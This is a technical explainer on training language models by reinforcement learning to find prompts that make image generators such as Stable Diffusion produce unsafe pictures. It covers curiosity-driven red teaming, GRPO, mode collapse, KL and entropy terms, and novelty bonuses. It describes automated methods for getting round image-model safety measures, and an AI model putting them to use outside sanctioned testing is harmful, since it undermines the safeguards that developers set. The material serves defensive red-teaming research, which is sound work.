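# Reinforcement-learning prompt generators with curiosity and novelty rewards for testing image models

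## How a language model is trained to test an image generator

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some prompts lead these models to produce nudity, violence or other content that their developers want to prevent, and nobody can list all those prompts in advance. Red teaming means searching for them before users come across them. Human testers did most of this work at first, but their time is expensive and they can think of only so many prompts. Researchers have therefore passed part of the search to a language model, which writes test prompts and learns from the results by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs similar to those that earned high rewards.

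A model trained this way tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them. Researchers therefore add reward bonuses for randomness and for novelty. The novelty bonuses are also called curiosity rewards, after RL research in which a program earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

### The training loop

Training involves three models. The red-team policy is the language model being trained ("policy" is the RL term for whatever chooses the actions). The target model is the image generator under test. A safety classifier gives each picture a classifier score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the picture is to be unsafe. Training changes only the policy. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveys separate work that applies RL to the image generator itself, for example to make its pictures match their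 captions more closely.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used this loop to test Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their policy was GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

1. The policy receives an input: a line of instruction and a short numbered list of ordinary image prompts, with the last number left blank. Hong and colleagues drew the examples from a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and made 1,024 such inputs, each with two or three examples (their text and their template differ on the number). They made sure that the inputs did not themselves lead to unsafe pictures.
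2. The policy fills in the blank, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The result is a new test prompt.
3. The target model draws a picture from that prompt.
4. The classifier scores the picture.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. A prompt that scored better than expected becomes more probable the next time a similar input comes up, and a prompt that scored worse becomes less probable.

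In practice, the fifth step begins only after a full batch of prompts has been collected. For their text experiments, Hong and colleagues list settings of 128 prompts per round and four passes over them before the policy generates the next batch. In the image experiment, each method generated 10,000 test prompts in total.

In symbols, the policy $\pi$ receives an input $z$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and writes a prompt $x$; the target $p$ turns $x$ into a picture $y$; and the classifier gives the score $R(y)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

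$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{D},\quad x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z),\quad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x).$$

To keep the prompts readable, researchers nearly always subtract a KL penalty from the score as well. The penalty grows as the language model moves away from what it was before this training. Plain RL, the usual baseline, uses the score with this penalty and no diversity bonus.

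Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, designed their training loop so that the tester needs no access to the internals of the target or the classifier. RL can learn just from sending in text and getting a score back. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, build a similar loop around image models without training any weights. They use the classifier's output to change which example prompts are in the language model's input.

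### A single decision with a single reward

Prompt writing is a contextual bandit problem, which means that each episode has one input, one action and one reward. The action is the whole prompt, which is scored once, and the next input comes from the dataset regardless of what the last picture looked like. By contrast, RL developed around sequences of decisions, as in chess, where each move changes the position and the next move has to suit it.

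One can also treat each token as a small decision, as training code does, but the score still arrives only after the last token. Suppose the unwanted outcome is a teapot with two spouts, and the prompt "a copper teapot in a mirror at dusk" produces one. Perhaps only the mirror mattered, but the score doesn't show that, and the simplest form of training gives "copper" and "dusk" the same credit as "mirror". The policy can learn which word mattered only by writing many prompts, some with mirrors and some without. Perez and colleagues had a second network predict the final reward at every token, which gives the training algorithm a running estimate of how well an unfinished prompt is likely to do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, notes that it is hard to make such a network accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score.

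The one-step structure also changes what exploration means. A program in a maze explores by entering rooms it has not yet seen, but a red-team policy can explore only by writing a different prompt. The classifier score does not depend on how often the policy has already written the same prompt.

### PPO and GRPO

The fifth step usually uses one of two algorithms. Both start by calculating the advantage, which is a prompt's score minus the expected score for that input. A score of 0.6 gives a positive advantage if the policy usually gets 0.2 and a negative one if it usually gets 0.8. The algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score.

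Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the older one, PPO. It trains a value function, a network that learns alongside the policy to predict the coming reward, and subtracts the prediction. It then limits the size of each change. Let $r$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let $A$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

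$$\min\left(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right),$$

where "clip" cuts $r$ off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 10% and belonged to a successful prompt earns nothing further once its probability has reached 12%. The limit matters because the algorithm goes over each batch several times. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with none, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clip holds back each round, though, and has no grip on the sum of many rounds. Over a long run the policy can still travel, in small steps, all the way to a single prompt.

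GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*. It drops the value function. For each input the policy writes a group of outputs, and each output's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes four prompts for the same input, and their pictures score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update raises the probability of every token in the first prompt and lowers the probability of every token in the last, while the middle two prompts have no effect. The rest of the update, including the clip, follows PPO.

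The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives lower memory use as one reason for the change, since GRPO requires one fewer model. But GRPO needs more samples per input (*DeepSeekMath* used 64), and in red teaming each sample needs its own image. In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a red-team policy for image generators. The policy wrote a group of prompts for each seed example.

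Comparing outputs within a group has a weakness that affects diversity. If every output in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL term changes the weights. This can happen to a red-team policy early in training, when none of its prompts works, and late in training, when it writes one successful prompt over and over. Classifier scores seldom tie exactly, but near-ties are also a problem because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 yield the same four advantages as the widely spread scores above, so differences that may be only noise in the picture or the classifier affect the policy as much as large differences do.

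### From chatbots to image models

Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind and New York University, trained the first policies of this kind that later work builds on. The target chatbot and the red-team policy both started from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. They updated the policy with A2C, an older method that also uses a value function. Before RL, the policy wrote half a million questions for the chatbot, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After RL with the weakest KL penalty in the study, more than 40% of the policy's questions did.

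The questions also became less varied. In that most successful run, 78% of them contained the same word. The researchers wanted varied test cases to catch varied failures, and had added the KL penalty to keep RL from settling on one high-scoring output. At its weakest setting, the penalty was not enough to keep the questions varied.

Hong and colleagues adopted the scheme, replaced A2C with PPO, and added one bonus for randomness and two for novelty. They call their method curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT). Most of their experiments are on language models. In a short appendix on image generation, they report more varied prompts than plain RL at a comparable rate of unsafe images.

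### Collapse and coverage

A policy collapses when it converges on a few near-identical prompts. In the two-spouted teapot example, suppose the image generator makes the mistake in five situations: teapots in mirrors, behind steam, in crowded shop windows, in children's drawings and in heaps of broken china. Suppose also that prompts for these situations score 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 on average. A policy that divides its prompts evenly among the five averages 0.908, while one that only writes prompts like "a teapot in a mirror", "a blue teapot in a mirror" and "a teapot in a tall mirror" averages 0.95. Training maximises the average score, so a successful optimiser should produce collapse.

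Tied scores do little to preserve variety. If all five situations scored 0.95, any mixture of them would have the same average score, and the course of training would determine the mixture. Prompts that are already common appear in more batches, so training raises their probability more often and they become more common still. Hong and colleagues describe this reinforcement of the first few successes and conjecture that the lack of variety has two causes: maximising the score drives the policy towards a fixed answer, and nothing in the objective directs it to prompts that it has not tried. They use the bonus for randomness to address the first cause and the novelty bonuses to address the second.

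More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) starts from the same diagnosis and changes the objective, training the policy to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward rather than to maximize the average reward. The narrowing has also persisted after the move from PPO to GRPO. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites an earlier report of it under GRPO, in a set-up where the target was also being trained. In its own experiments, updating the target delayed the narrowing, but the difference between the conditions had disappeared by the 24th iteration.

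Collapse reduces coverage, which is the fraction of distinct kinds of failure that a set of test prompts reaches. The mirror policy has a success rate of 95% but covers only one of the five faults. A developer who used its prompts to repair the generator would fix mirrors and leave the other four faults in place. Nobody knows how many kinds of failure a real image generator has, so researchers can't calculate coverage. They measure how much the prompts differ from one another as a proxy, but this variety can be high even when coverage is low. For example, a thousand differently worded prompts about mirrors would look varied and still cover one fault.

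It remains unclear whether the bonuses widen coverage or only vary the wording of prompts that expose the same few failures. It is also unclear how they affect fluency (whether the policy keeps writing prompts that a person might plausibly type) and stability (whether repeated training runs give similar results). *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), which tested language models, gives grounds for both concerns. RL made its policies more effective than the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, but the untrained model's successful prompts were on average slightly more varied than those of the best trained policies. Adding a diversity reward raised both variety and success on unfamiliar tests in some cases. It also made training less stable, and some runs ended with very poor red-team models.

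## What the KL penalty and the entropy bonus favour

Plain RL subtracts a KL penalty from the classifier score, and CRT adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy's output. For a fixed reward, one can calculate the policy that maximises the combined objective. With the weights that Hong and colleagues chose, that policy still concentrates on the highest-scoring prompts, and a prompt's resemblance to ordinary language has little effect on its probability.

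### The objective and its best policy

Leave the novelty bonuses aside and consider a single input. Let $R(x)$ be the average classifier score of the pictures that the target model draws from prompt $x$. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights, and

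$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)},\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_x \pi(x)\log\pi(x).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if the policy always writes the same prompt. If it chooses evenly among 1,000 prompts, the entropy is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. The KL divergence is zero if the policy matches the reference model. If the reference model gives a 20-token prompt a probability of $10^{-26}$, about one in 20 per token, a policy that writes only that prompt has a KL divergence of about 60. At $\beta=0.001$ the penalty is 0.06, compared with a classifier score that ranges from 0 to 1.

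The penalty and the bonus overlap. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)]$, which turns the objective into

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right]+(\beta+\lambda)H(\pi).$$

The KL penalty therefore already includes an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ and a reward for text that is likely under the reference model.

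To find the optimum, treat the probability of each prompt as a variable and require the probabilities to add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one prompt to another can't improve $J$, so the derivative must be the same constant $c$ for every prompt:

$$R(x)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)-(\beta+\lambda)\left(\log\pi(x)+1\right)=c.$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta+\lambda}\right),$$

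where $\propto$ means that one still has to divide by the sum over all prompts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same steps for the KL penalty alone. There is no other optimum. Any policy $\pi$ falls short of the best value by $(\beta+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is zero only when the two policies are identical. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this result for $\lambda=0$.

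Dividing the formula for one prompt by the formula for another removes the unknown sum and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta+\lambda}\right).$$

### The optimum with CRT's weights

Hong and colleagues set $\beta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.01$. They do not derive the optimum or report the figures below, which come from putting their weights into the formula.

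If two prompts are equally likely under the reference model and their average scores differ by 0.1, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring prompt without the entropy bonus are $e^{0.1/0.001}=e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$ to 1. With the bonus, they are $e^{0.1/0.011}$, or about 8,900 to 1.

The two-spouted teapots show what this means for a whole set of failures. Treat each of the five situations as one prompt, and suppose that all five are equally likely under the reference model. Out of 10,000 prompts, the optimal policy would write on average:

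| Situation | Score | KL penalty only | KL penalty and entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | 0.95 | nearly 10,000 | 7,021 |
| Steam | 0.94 | 0.5 | 2,829 |
| Shop windows | 0.90 | practically 0 | 75 |
| Children's drawings | 0.90 | practically 0 | 75 |
| Broken china | 0.85 | practically 0 | 0.8 |

The bonus makes a difference for steam, which is only 0.01 behind. It does almost nothing for broken china, even though a score of 0.85 makes it an excellent test prompt. Collapse is weaker than before, but a developer with 10,000 prompts might still never see the broken china.

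A larger $\lambda$ would spread the prompts further. At $\lambda=0.1$, broken china would make up 11% of them. But it would also favour prompts that expose nothing. A harmless prompt with a score of 0 would be only about 12,000 times less likely than the mirror prompt, so if there were more than 12,000 harmless prompts for every successful one, most of the output would be harmless.

The exponential also magnifies errors in the classifier. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators by RL, derives the same odds for the KL penalty and notes that they depend on the measured reward, even when it ranks two outputs wrongly. If a classifier overrates one prompt's pictures by 0.1, the error produces a preference of 8,900 to 1 for that prompt under CRT's weights.

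### How much ordinary language counts

At the optimum, the most probable prompt is the one with the highest value of $R(x)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$. With $\beta=0.001$, a change of wording that makes a prompt a million times less likely under the reference model lowers the second term by $0.001\times\ln(10^6)$, or about 0.014. A gain of 0.014 in the classifier score offsets this, and a gain from 0 to 1 would offset a drop in likelihood by a factor of $10^{434}$. At this weight, the KL penalty favours ordinary prompts over strange ones only when their scores are almost equal.

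The entropy bonus keeps this ranking but narrows the gaps. If two prompts have equal scores but one is a million times less likely under the reference model, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone preserves those million-to-one odds. Adding the entropy bonus shrinks the odds to $10^{6/11}$, or about 3.5 to 1. Strange prompts vastly outnumber ordinary ones, so they can take up a large share of the output even if each one is rare.

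In an extreme case, the entropy bonus outweighs the classifier score. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A policy that picked 20 tokens at random, the length limit in CRT's instruction-following experiments, would have an entropy of about 216 and earn a bonus of 2.16, while one that repeated a single perfect prompt would earn at most 1. For the KL penalty to bring the random policy's reward below that, its divergence would have to exceed 1,100, or more than 55 per token. Hong and colleagues added a separate gibberish penalty in these experiments, and they report that most of the resulting text passed as readable.

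Their policies evidently did not reach the optimum of the formula with the KL penalty and entropy bonus alone, and there are good reasons to expect this of a finite run. In their text experiments, they sampled with "top-p" 0.92, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 92% and discards the rest. The policy never writes the discarded tokens, so it cannot learn from them. In text continuation, they also trained only part of GPT-2's weights, which limits the distributions the policy can represent.

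Noise in the scores also matters. If the scores of individual pictures from the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating the prompt's average to within a standard error of 0.001 would take 40,000 pictures, four times as many as each method generated in the whole image experiment. A run the size of that experiment can't act on differences of 0.001, so odds such as $e^{100}$ show which way the objective pushes the policy, but no one should expect to measure them.

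### Does RL converge to a single prompt?

Hong and colleagues cite Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes for their view that maximising the score drives the policy towards a fixed answer. The argument is correct if the reward is the classifier score alone and one prompt is best. If several prompts tie for best, a deterministic policy, which always gives the same output for the same input, is only one of many solutions.

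Hong and colleagues' argument does not strictly apply to their plain RL baseline, because that baseline includes a KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) notes that the optimum under such a penalty is random, since it gives some probability to every output that the reference model can produce. But some of those probabilities can be as small as $e^{-100}$, and no training run will ever draw a prompt that rare. They therefore don't support the conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the penalty prevents collapse. When scores differ by much more than 0.001, Hong and colleagues are right about their baseline in practice, even though their theorem concerns a different objective.

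When scores are tied, the training process causes the narrowing, which can be complete. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a choice among several options that all earn 1 and one that earns 0. Without a KL penalty and with small enough training steps, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the simplest RL algorithm of this family, end up on a single good option with probability 1, and which one depends on chance.

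Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar effect without the sampling noise. In their model, the rate at which outcome $i$ gains on outcome $j$ is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j,$$

where $p$ is an outcome's probability and $A$ is its advantage. Suppose two prompts score 1 and have probabilities of 20% and 10%, while all the others score 0. The average score is 0.3, so both successful prompts have an advantage of 0.7. The products are 0.14 and 0.07, and the more common prompt pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth of its lead as exponential, which seems too strong for ties. As failures disappear, the average approaches 1 and both advantages approach zero, so the lead grows more and more slowly.

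Their claim that collapse is inevitable also holds only when the score is the sole objective. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes the optimum and determines how probability is divided among prompts with tied scores. With the KL penalty alone, tied prompts keep the proportions they had under the reference model, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* proves that REINFORCE preserves these proportions if it converges. Adding CRT's entropy bonus would shrink a starting ratio of 1,000 to 1 between tied prompts to about 1.9 to 1. The bonus therefore reduces imbalances inherited from the reference model much more than those caused by differences in score.

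### Recent explanations of collapse under a KL penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the objective. If the optimum has only one peak, a better training algorithm will just reach that peak more reliably. They give 0.001, which is also CRT's $\beta$, as an example of a KL weight so low that effectively one solution remains. They add that entropy regularisation has the same weakness, because equal increases in reward still multiply probability by a constant factor.

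*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that the usual KL penalty encourages the policy to settle on one likely solution because it averages over the policy's own outputs. Reversing the direction of the divergence, so that it averages over the reference model's outputs, would heavily penalise the policy for abandoning prompts that were common before training. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction changes the shape of the optimum but does not guarantee variety, which depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards. The formula supports them about the optimum, since a policy that matches $\pi^*$ exactly keeps every peak that $\pi^*$ has. The direction may matter more in a finite run, because a policy that has stopped writing a kind of prompt gets no signal from prompts of that kind.

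*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training tasks, and can suppress correct steps that had low probability under the original model. This is a serious drawback of strengthening the penalty in red teaming, where the reference model may be poor at finding failures.

Even a successful entropy bonus may spread probability evenly over wordings rather than subjects. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the policy found both early in training, but later it reached the first nearly every time. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would lead there 83% of the time, so training skewed the policy well beyond what entropy alone would produce. Even without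 this extra skew, if mirrors allow five times as many successful wordings as broken china, a policy that spreads itself evenly over wordings will test mirrors five times as often.

Sinha and colleagues correct for this by dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the current group of samples. On a causal reasoning task with a known list of valid answers, ordinary GRPO found 16% of the answers, while their method found between 18% and 44% across 15 settings. The method requires a way to tell when two outputs count as the same outcome, and image testers have no complete list of failures to use for this. It also cannot be applied directly to PPO with a value function, which CRT uses.

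GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, until all good outputs have the same value of $R+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They report more varied outputs with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules. In red teaming, this would have the drawback of cancelling the preference for ordinary language among successful prompts.

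### Randomness without memory

For a single prompt $x$, the entropy bonus is $-\lambda\log\pi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt's current probability. If two prompts are equally likely now, they get the same bonus, even if the policy has generated one a thousand times and the other never.

Suppose a policy chooses evenly among 1,000 prompts about teapots in mirrors. The entropy bonus averages 0.069 per prompt. After 10,000 draws, the policy has almost certainly written all of them, most of them many times, and the bonus is still 0.069. The policy could also ignore its input and earn the same bonus by drawing from these 1,000 prompts for each of the 1,024 inputs in the image experiment.

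The bonus can also fail to bring back a prompt that the policy has almost stopped writing. A prompt with a probability of one in a billion would earn a bonus of about 0.21, which is large compared with most differences in score. But the policy receives the bonus only when it writes the prompt, which would happen on average once in a billion attempts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work by Eysenbach and Levine for the similar point that an entropy bonus is not enough once a policy has become confident in a poor solution.

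A higher sampling temperature acts much like a larger entropy bonus. It raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so at $T=2$, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1. Applying it to the probabilities of whole prompts under $\pi^*$ would give exactly the optimum for a larger bonus, with $T(\beta+\lambda)$ in place of $\beta+\lambda$. With CRT's weights, a temperature of 2 corresponds to raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.021, and it reduces the odds of 8,900 to 1 to about 94 to 1. Language models apply temperature one token at a time, so the match is only approximate in practice. A higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more likely whether or not they help. On school mathematics problems, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* found that a higher temperature made a model's reasoning more varied and its answers less accurate on average.

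Temperature keeps no record of earlier prompts either. Hong and colleagues call such methods "memory-independent", since a policy can remain random and still repeat prompts it has already tried. A novelty bonus compares each prompt with a stored pool of earlier ones, so the reward for the same prompt falls as similar prompts accumulate. This moves the optimum during training.

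## How novelty bonuses are computed and what they reward

A novelty bonus is based on how much a new prompt or picture differs from earlier ones. Researchers who test image models measure this difference by comparing the prompts' wording, the prompts' meaning, or the pictures themselves. Novelty bonuses come from reinforcement learning in games and robotics, where novelty usually means something different.

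### Curiosity in games and robotics

Some games give points so rarely that a program acting at random may never earn any. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, most published programs averaged close to zero. The usual remedy is to add a bonus to the game's own reward. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) writes the sum as

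$$r_t=e_t+\beta\, i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the reward from the game at step $t$, $i_t$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is a weight (unrelated to the KL weight).

The simplest bonus counts visits. If the program has been in a situation $N$ times, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. But the same screen of pixels hardly ever comes up twice, which leaves nearly every count at zero and makes everything look equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If $\rho$ is a screen's probability now and $\rho'$ is its probability after one more sighting, the pseudo-count is

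$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If seeing a screen once raises its estimated probability from 2% to 3%, its pseudo-count is only about 1.9, because the estimate changed a lot. A rise from 2% to 2.1% gives about 20. A screen that resembles familiar ones can have a high pseudo-count even on its first appearance. With a bonus based on the pseudo-count, the program learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

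Another family of bonuses rewards surprise. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained a network to predict what the program would see after its next action, and used the prediction error as the bonus:

$$i_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2,$$

where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a vector describing the next screen, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the predicted vector and $\eta$ sets the scale. Noise is a trap for this kind of bonus. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, so a program that earns rewards for errors in predicting pixels could watch the leaves for ever. Pathak and colleagues therefore learned $\phi$ from a different task, which was to work out from two successive screens what action the program had taken. Leaves don't help with that task, so $\phi$ has no reason to include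 them. In *Super Mario Bros*, a program trained on this bonus alone, with no reward from the game, crossed a significant part of the first level.

Hong and colleagues also cite robotics work by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, part of a tradition that often rewards learning progress, meaning how much prediction error falls after new experience. An agent watching leaves in the wind would earn little, because watching them doesn't make them easier to predict. But learning progress is hard to measure, and Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute it.

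A red-team policy's next input comes from the dataset regardless of what it writes, so there is no next screen to predict. Counting has the same problem as with pixels, because two nearly identical prompts can still count as different. Hong and colleagues instead measured how similar each prompt was to the earlier prompts in the reference pool.

A novelty bonus based on counts fades permanently because counts never go down, but one based on average similarity to a pool of prompts can recover as the pool's proportions change. Suppose 10 of the first 100 prompts are about teapots in mirrors and none of the next 9,900 are. The count for that topic is still 10, but its share of the pool has dropped from 10% to 0.1%, so most of the similarity-based bonus for writing about it has returned.

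### Three ways to measure similarity

The bonus for new wording uses SelfBLEU, which is based on BLEU, a score for comparing machine translations with human ones. BLEU looks at n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words, and measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. For SelfBLEU, the references are the other texts in the same collection. Hong and colleagues use all the policy's earlier prompts, $\mathcal{X}$, and define the bonus for a prompt $x$ as

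$$B_{\text{words}}(x)=-\sum_{n=1}^{K}\mathrm{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal X}(x,n).$$

Their formula shows a sum over n-gram lengths, although their text describes an average. The average would lie between −1 and 0.

The bonus for new meaning uses sentence embeddings. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of a prompt and the pool contains $m$ earlier prompts, the bonus is

$$B_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}.$$

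The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Wang and colleagues give the formula in this form. Hong and colleagues print it without the $1/m$, but also describe the bonus as bounded between 0 and 1, like the classifier score. An unaveraged sum could not stay within that range. With 40,000 stored prompts and a typical similarity of 0.3, it would be −12,000 and far outweigh the classifier score. The averaged form fits their description, apart from the minus sign, and the calculations below use it.

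Wang and colleagues added a third bonus, which compares the pictures:

$$B_{\text{image}}(y)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'\in\mathcal Y}\frac{\psi(y)\cdot\psi(y')}{\|\psi(y)\|\,\|\psi(y')\|}.$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is a pool of $m$ earlier pictures and $\psi$ is the embedding from DreamSim, a model designed to match human judgments of visual similarity. Two prompts with no words in common can produce almost the same picture, and only this bonus would measure that repetition directly. However, the image bonus is noisier than the text bonuses, because an image generator can produce different pictures from the same prompt.

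Both teams weighted each text bonus at 1.0, the same as the classifier score, and Wang and colleagues weighted the image bonus at 0.5. The bonus values are mostly negative, so they act as penalties for resemblance, but only the differences between prompts affect which one training favours. Both teams also used nearly the same formulas to evaluate the finished sets of prompts.

### Similarity to the centre of the pool

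The meaning bonus has a simple geometric form. Let $u(x)=\phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$ be the prompt's embedding scaled to length 1. A cosine similarity is then a plain dot product, and the average can move inside it:

$$\frac1m\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}u(x)\cdot u(x')=u(x)\cdot\left(\frac1m\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}u(x')\right)=u(x)\cdot c.$$

The vector $c$ is the average of the pool's unit vectors, so $B_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-u(x)\cdot c$, and the pool affects the bonus only through $c$. Two pools with the same average give every prompt the same bonus, even if one is evenly spread and the other consists of a few tight clusters. The same is true of the image bonus.

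The policy gets a higher bonus for moving away from the centre of the pool, which is different from filling gaps in it. Suppose half the pool is about teapots in mirrors, half is about teapots behind steam, and the two groups of embeddings are at right angles. The policy has never tried a teapot in a steamed-up mirror. If that prompt's embedding lies exactly halfway between the two groups, at 45 degrees to each, its similarity to every stored prompt is $\cos 45^\circ$, so its average similarity is about 0.71. An exact copy of a stored mirror prompt has a similarity of 1 with half the pool and 0 with the other half, for an average of 0.5. The copy therefore gets a higher bonus than the new prompt, −0.5 compared with about −0.71.

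The same thing happens at other angles. If the groups are $2a$ degrees apart, the untried prompt has an average similarity of $\cos a$ and the copy has $\cos^2 a$, which is smaller whenever $a$ is between 0 and 90 degrees. An untried prompt scores better when it lies off to one side of both groups, as a prompt about a wholly new subject probably would.

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a method for testing chatbots, compares each prompt only with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the pool and uses the negative average of those $k$ similarities as the bonus. In the teapot example, if $k$ is less than half the pool, the copy's neighbours are all mirror prompts, so its average similarity is 1. The untried steamed-up mirror prompt still averages 0.71, so it now gets the higher bonus.

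### SelfBLEU and a growing pool

SelfBLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any stored prompt, rather than averaging over the pool, so different n-grams can match different prompts. For example, "a copper teapot in a mirror at dusk" has seven two-word sequences. If the pool contains "a copper teapot on a shelf" and "a cat in a mirror", four of the seven have a match. Adding "a teapot in a garden at dusk" raises this to six, and adding "a face in the mirror at noon" raises it to seven. The prompt now has no new two-word sequences, even though no stored prompt describes the same scene.

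Adding prompts to the pool never reduces the number of matches. If a pair of words occurs in one prompt in 1,000, a random pool of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of not containing it. For a pool of 10,000, the chance is less than 0.01%. As the pool grows, nearly every ordinary prompt gets close to the maximum overlap for short sequences, and this part of the bonus no longer distinguishes between them. This happens later for longer sequences because they are rarer. A sequence that occurs in one prompt in 100,000 has about a 67% chance of being missing from a pool of 40,000.

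Once the pool is saturated with ordinary phrases, odd ones, including nonsense, still earn a larger bonus. After a phrase has entered the pool, using it for the thousandth time reduces the bonus no more than using it for the second.

Bonuses based on prediction error have a comparable weakness in games. They may vanish during training and then no longer encourage exploration, according to *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022). The SelfBLEU bonus approaches −1 instead of 0, but it also stops encouraging exploration if every prompt gets −1.

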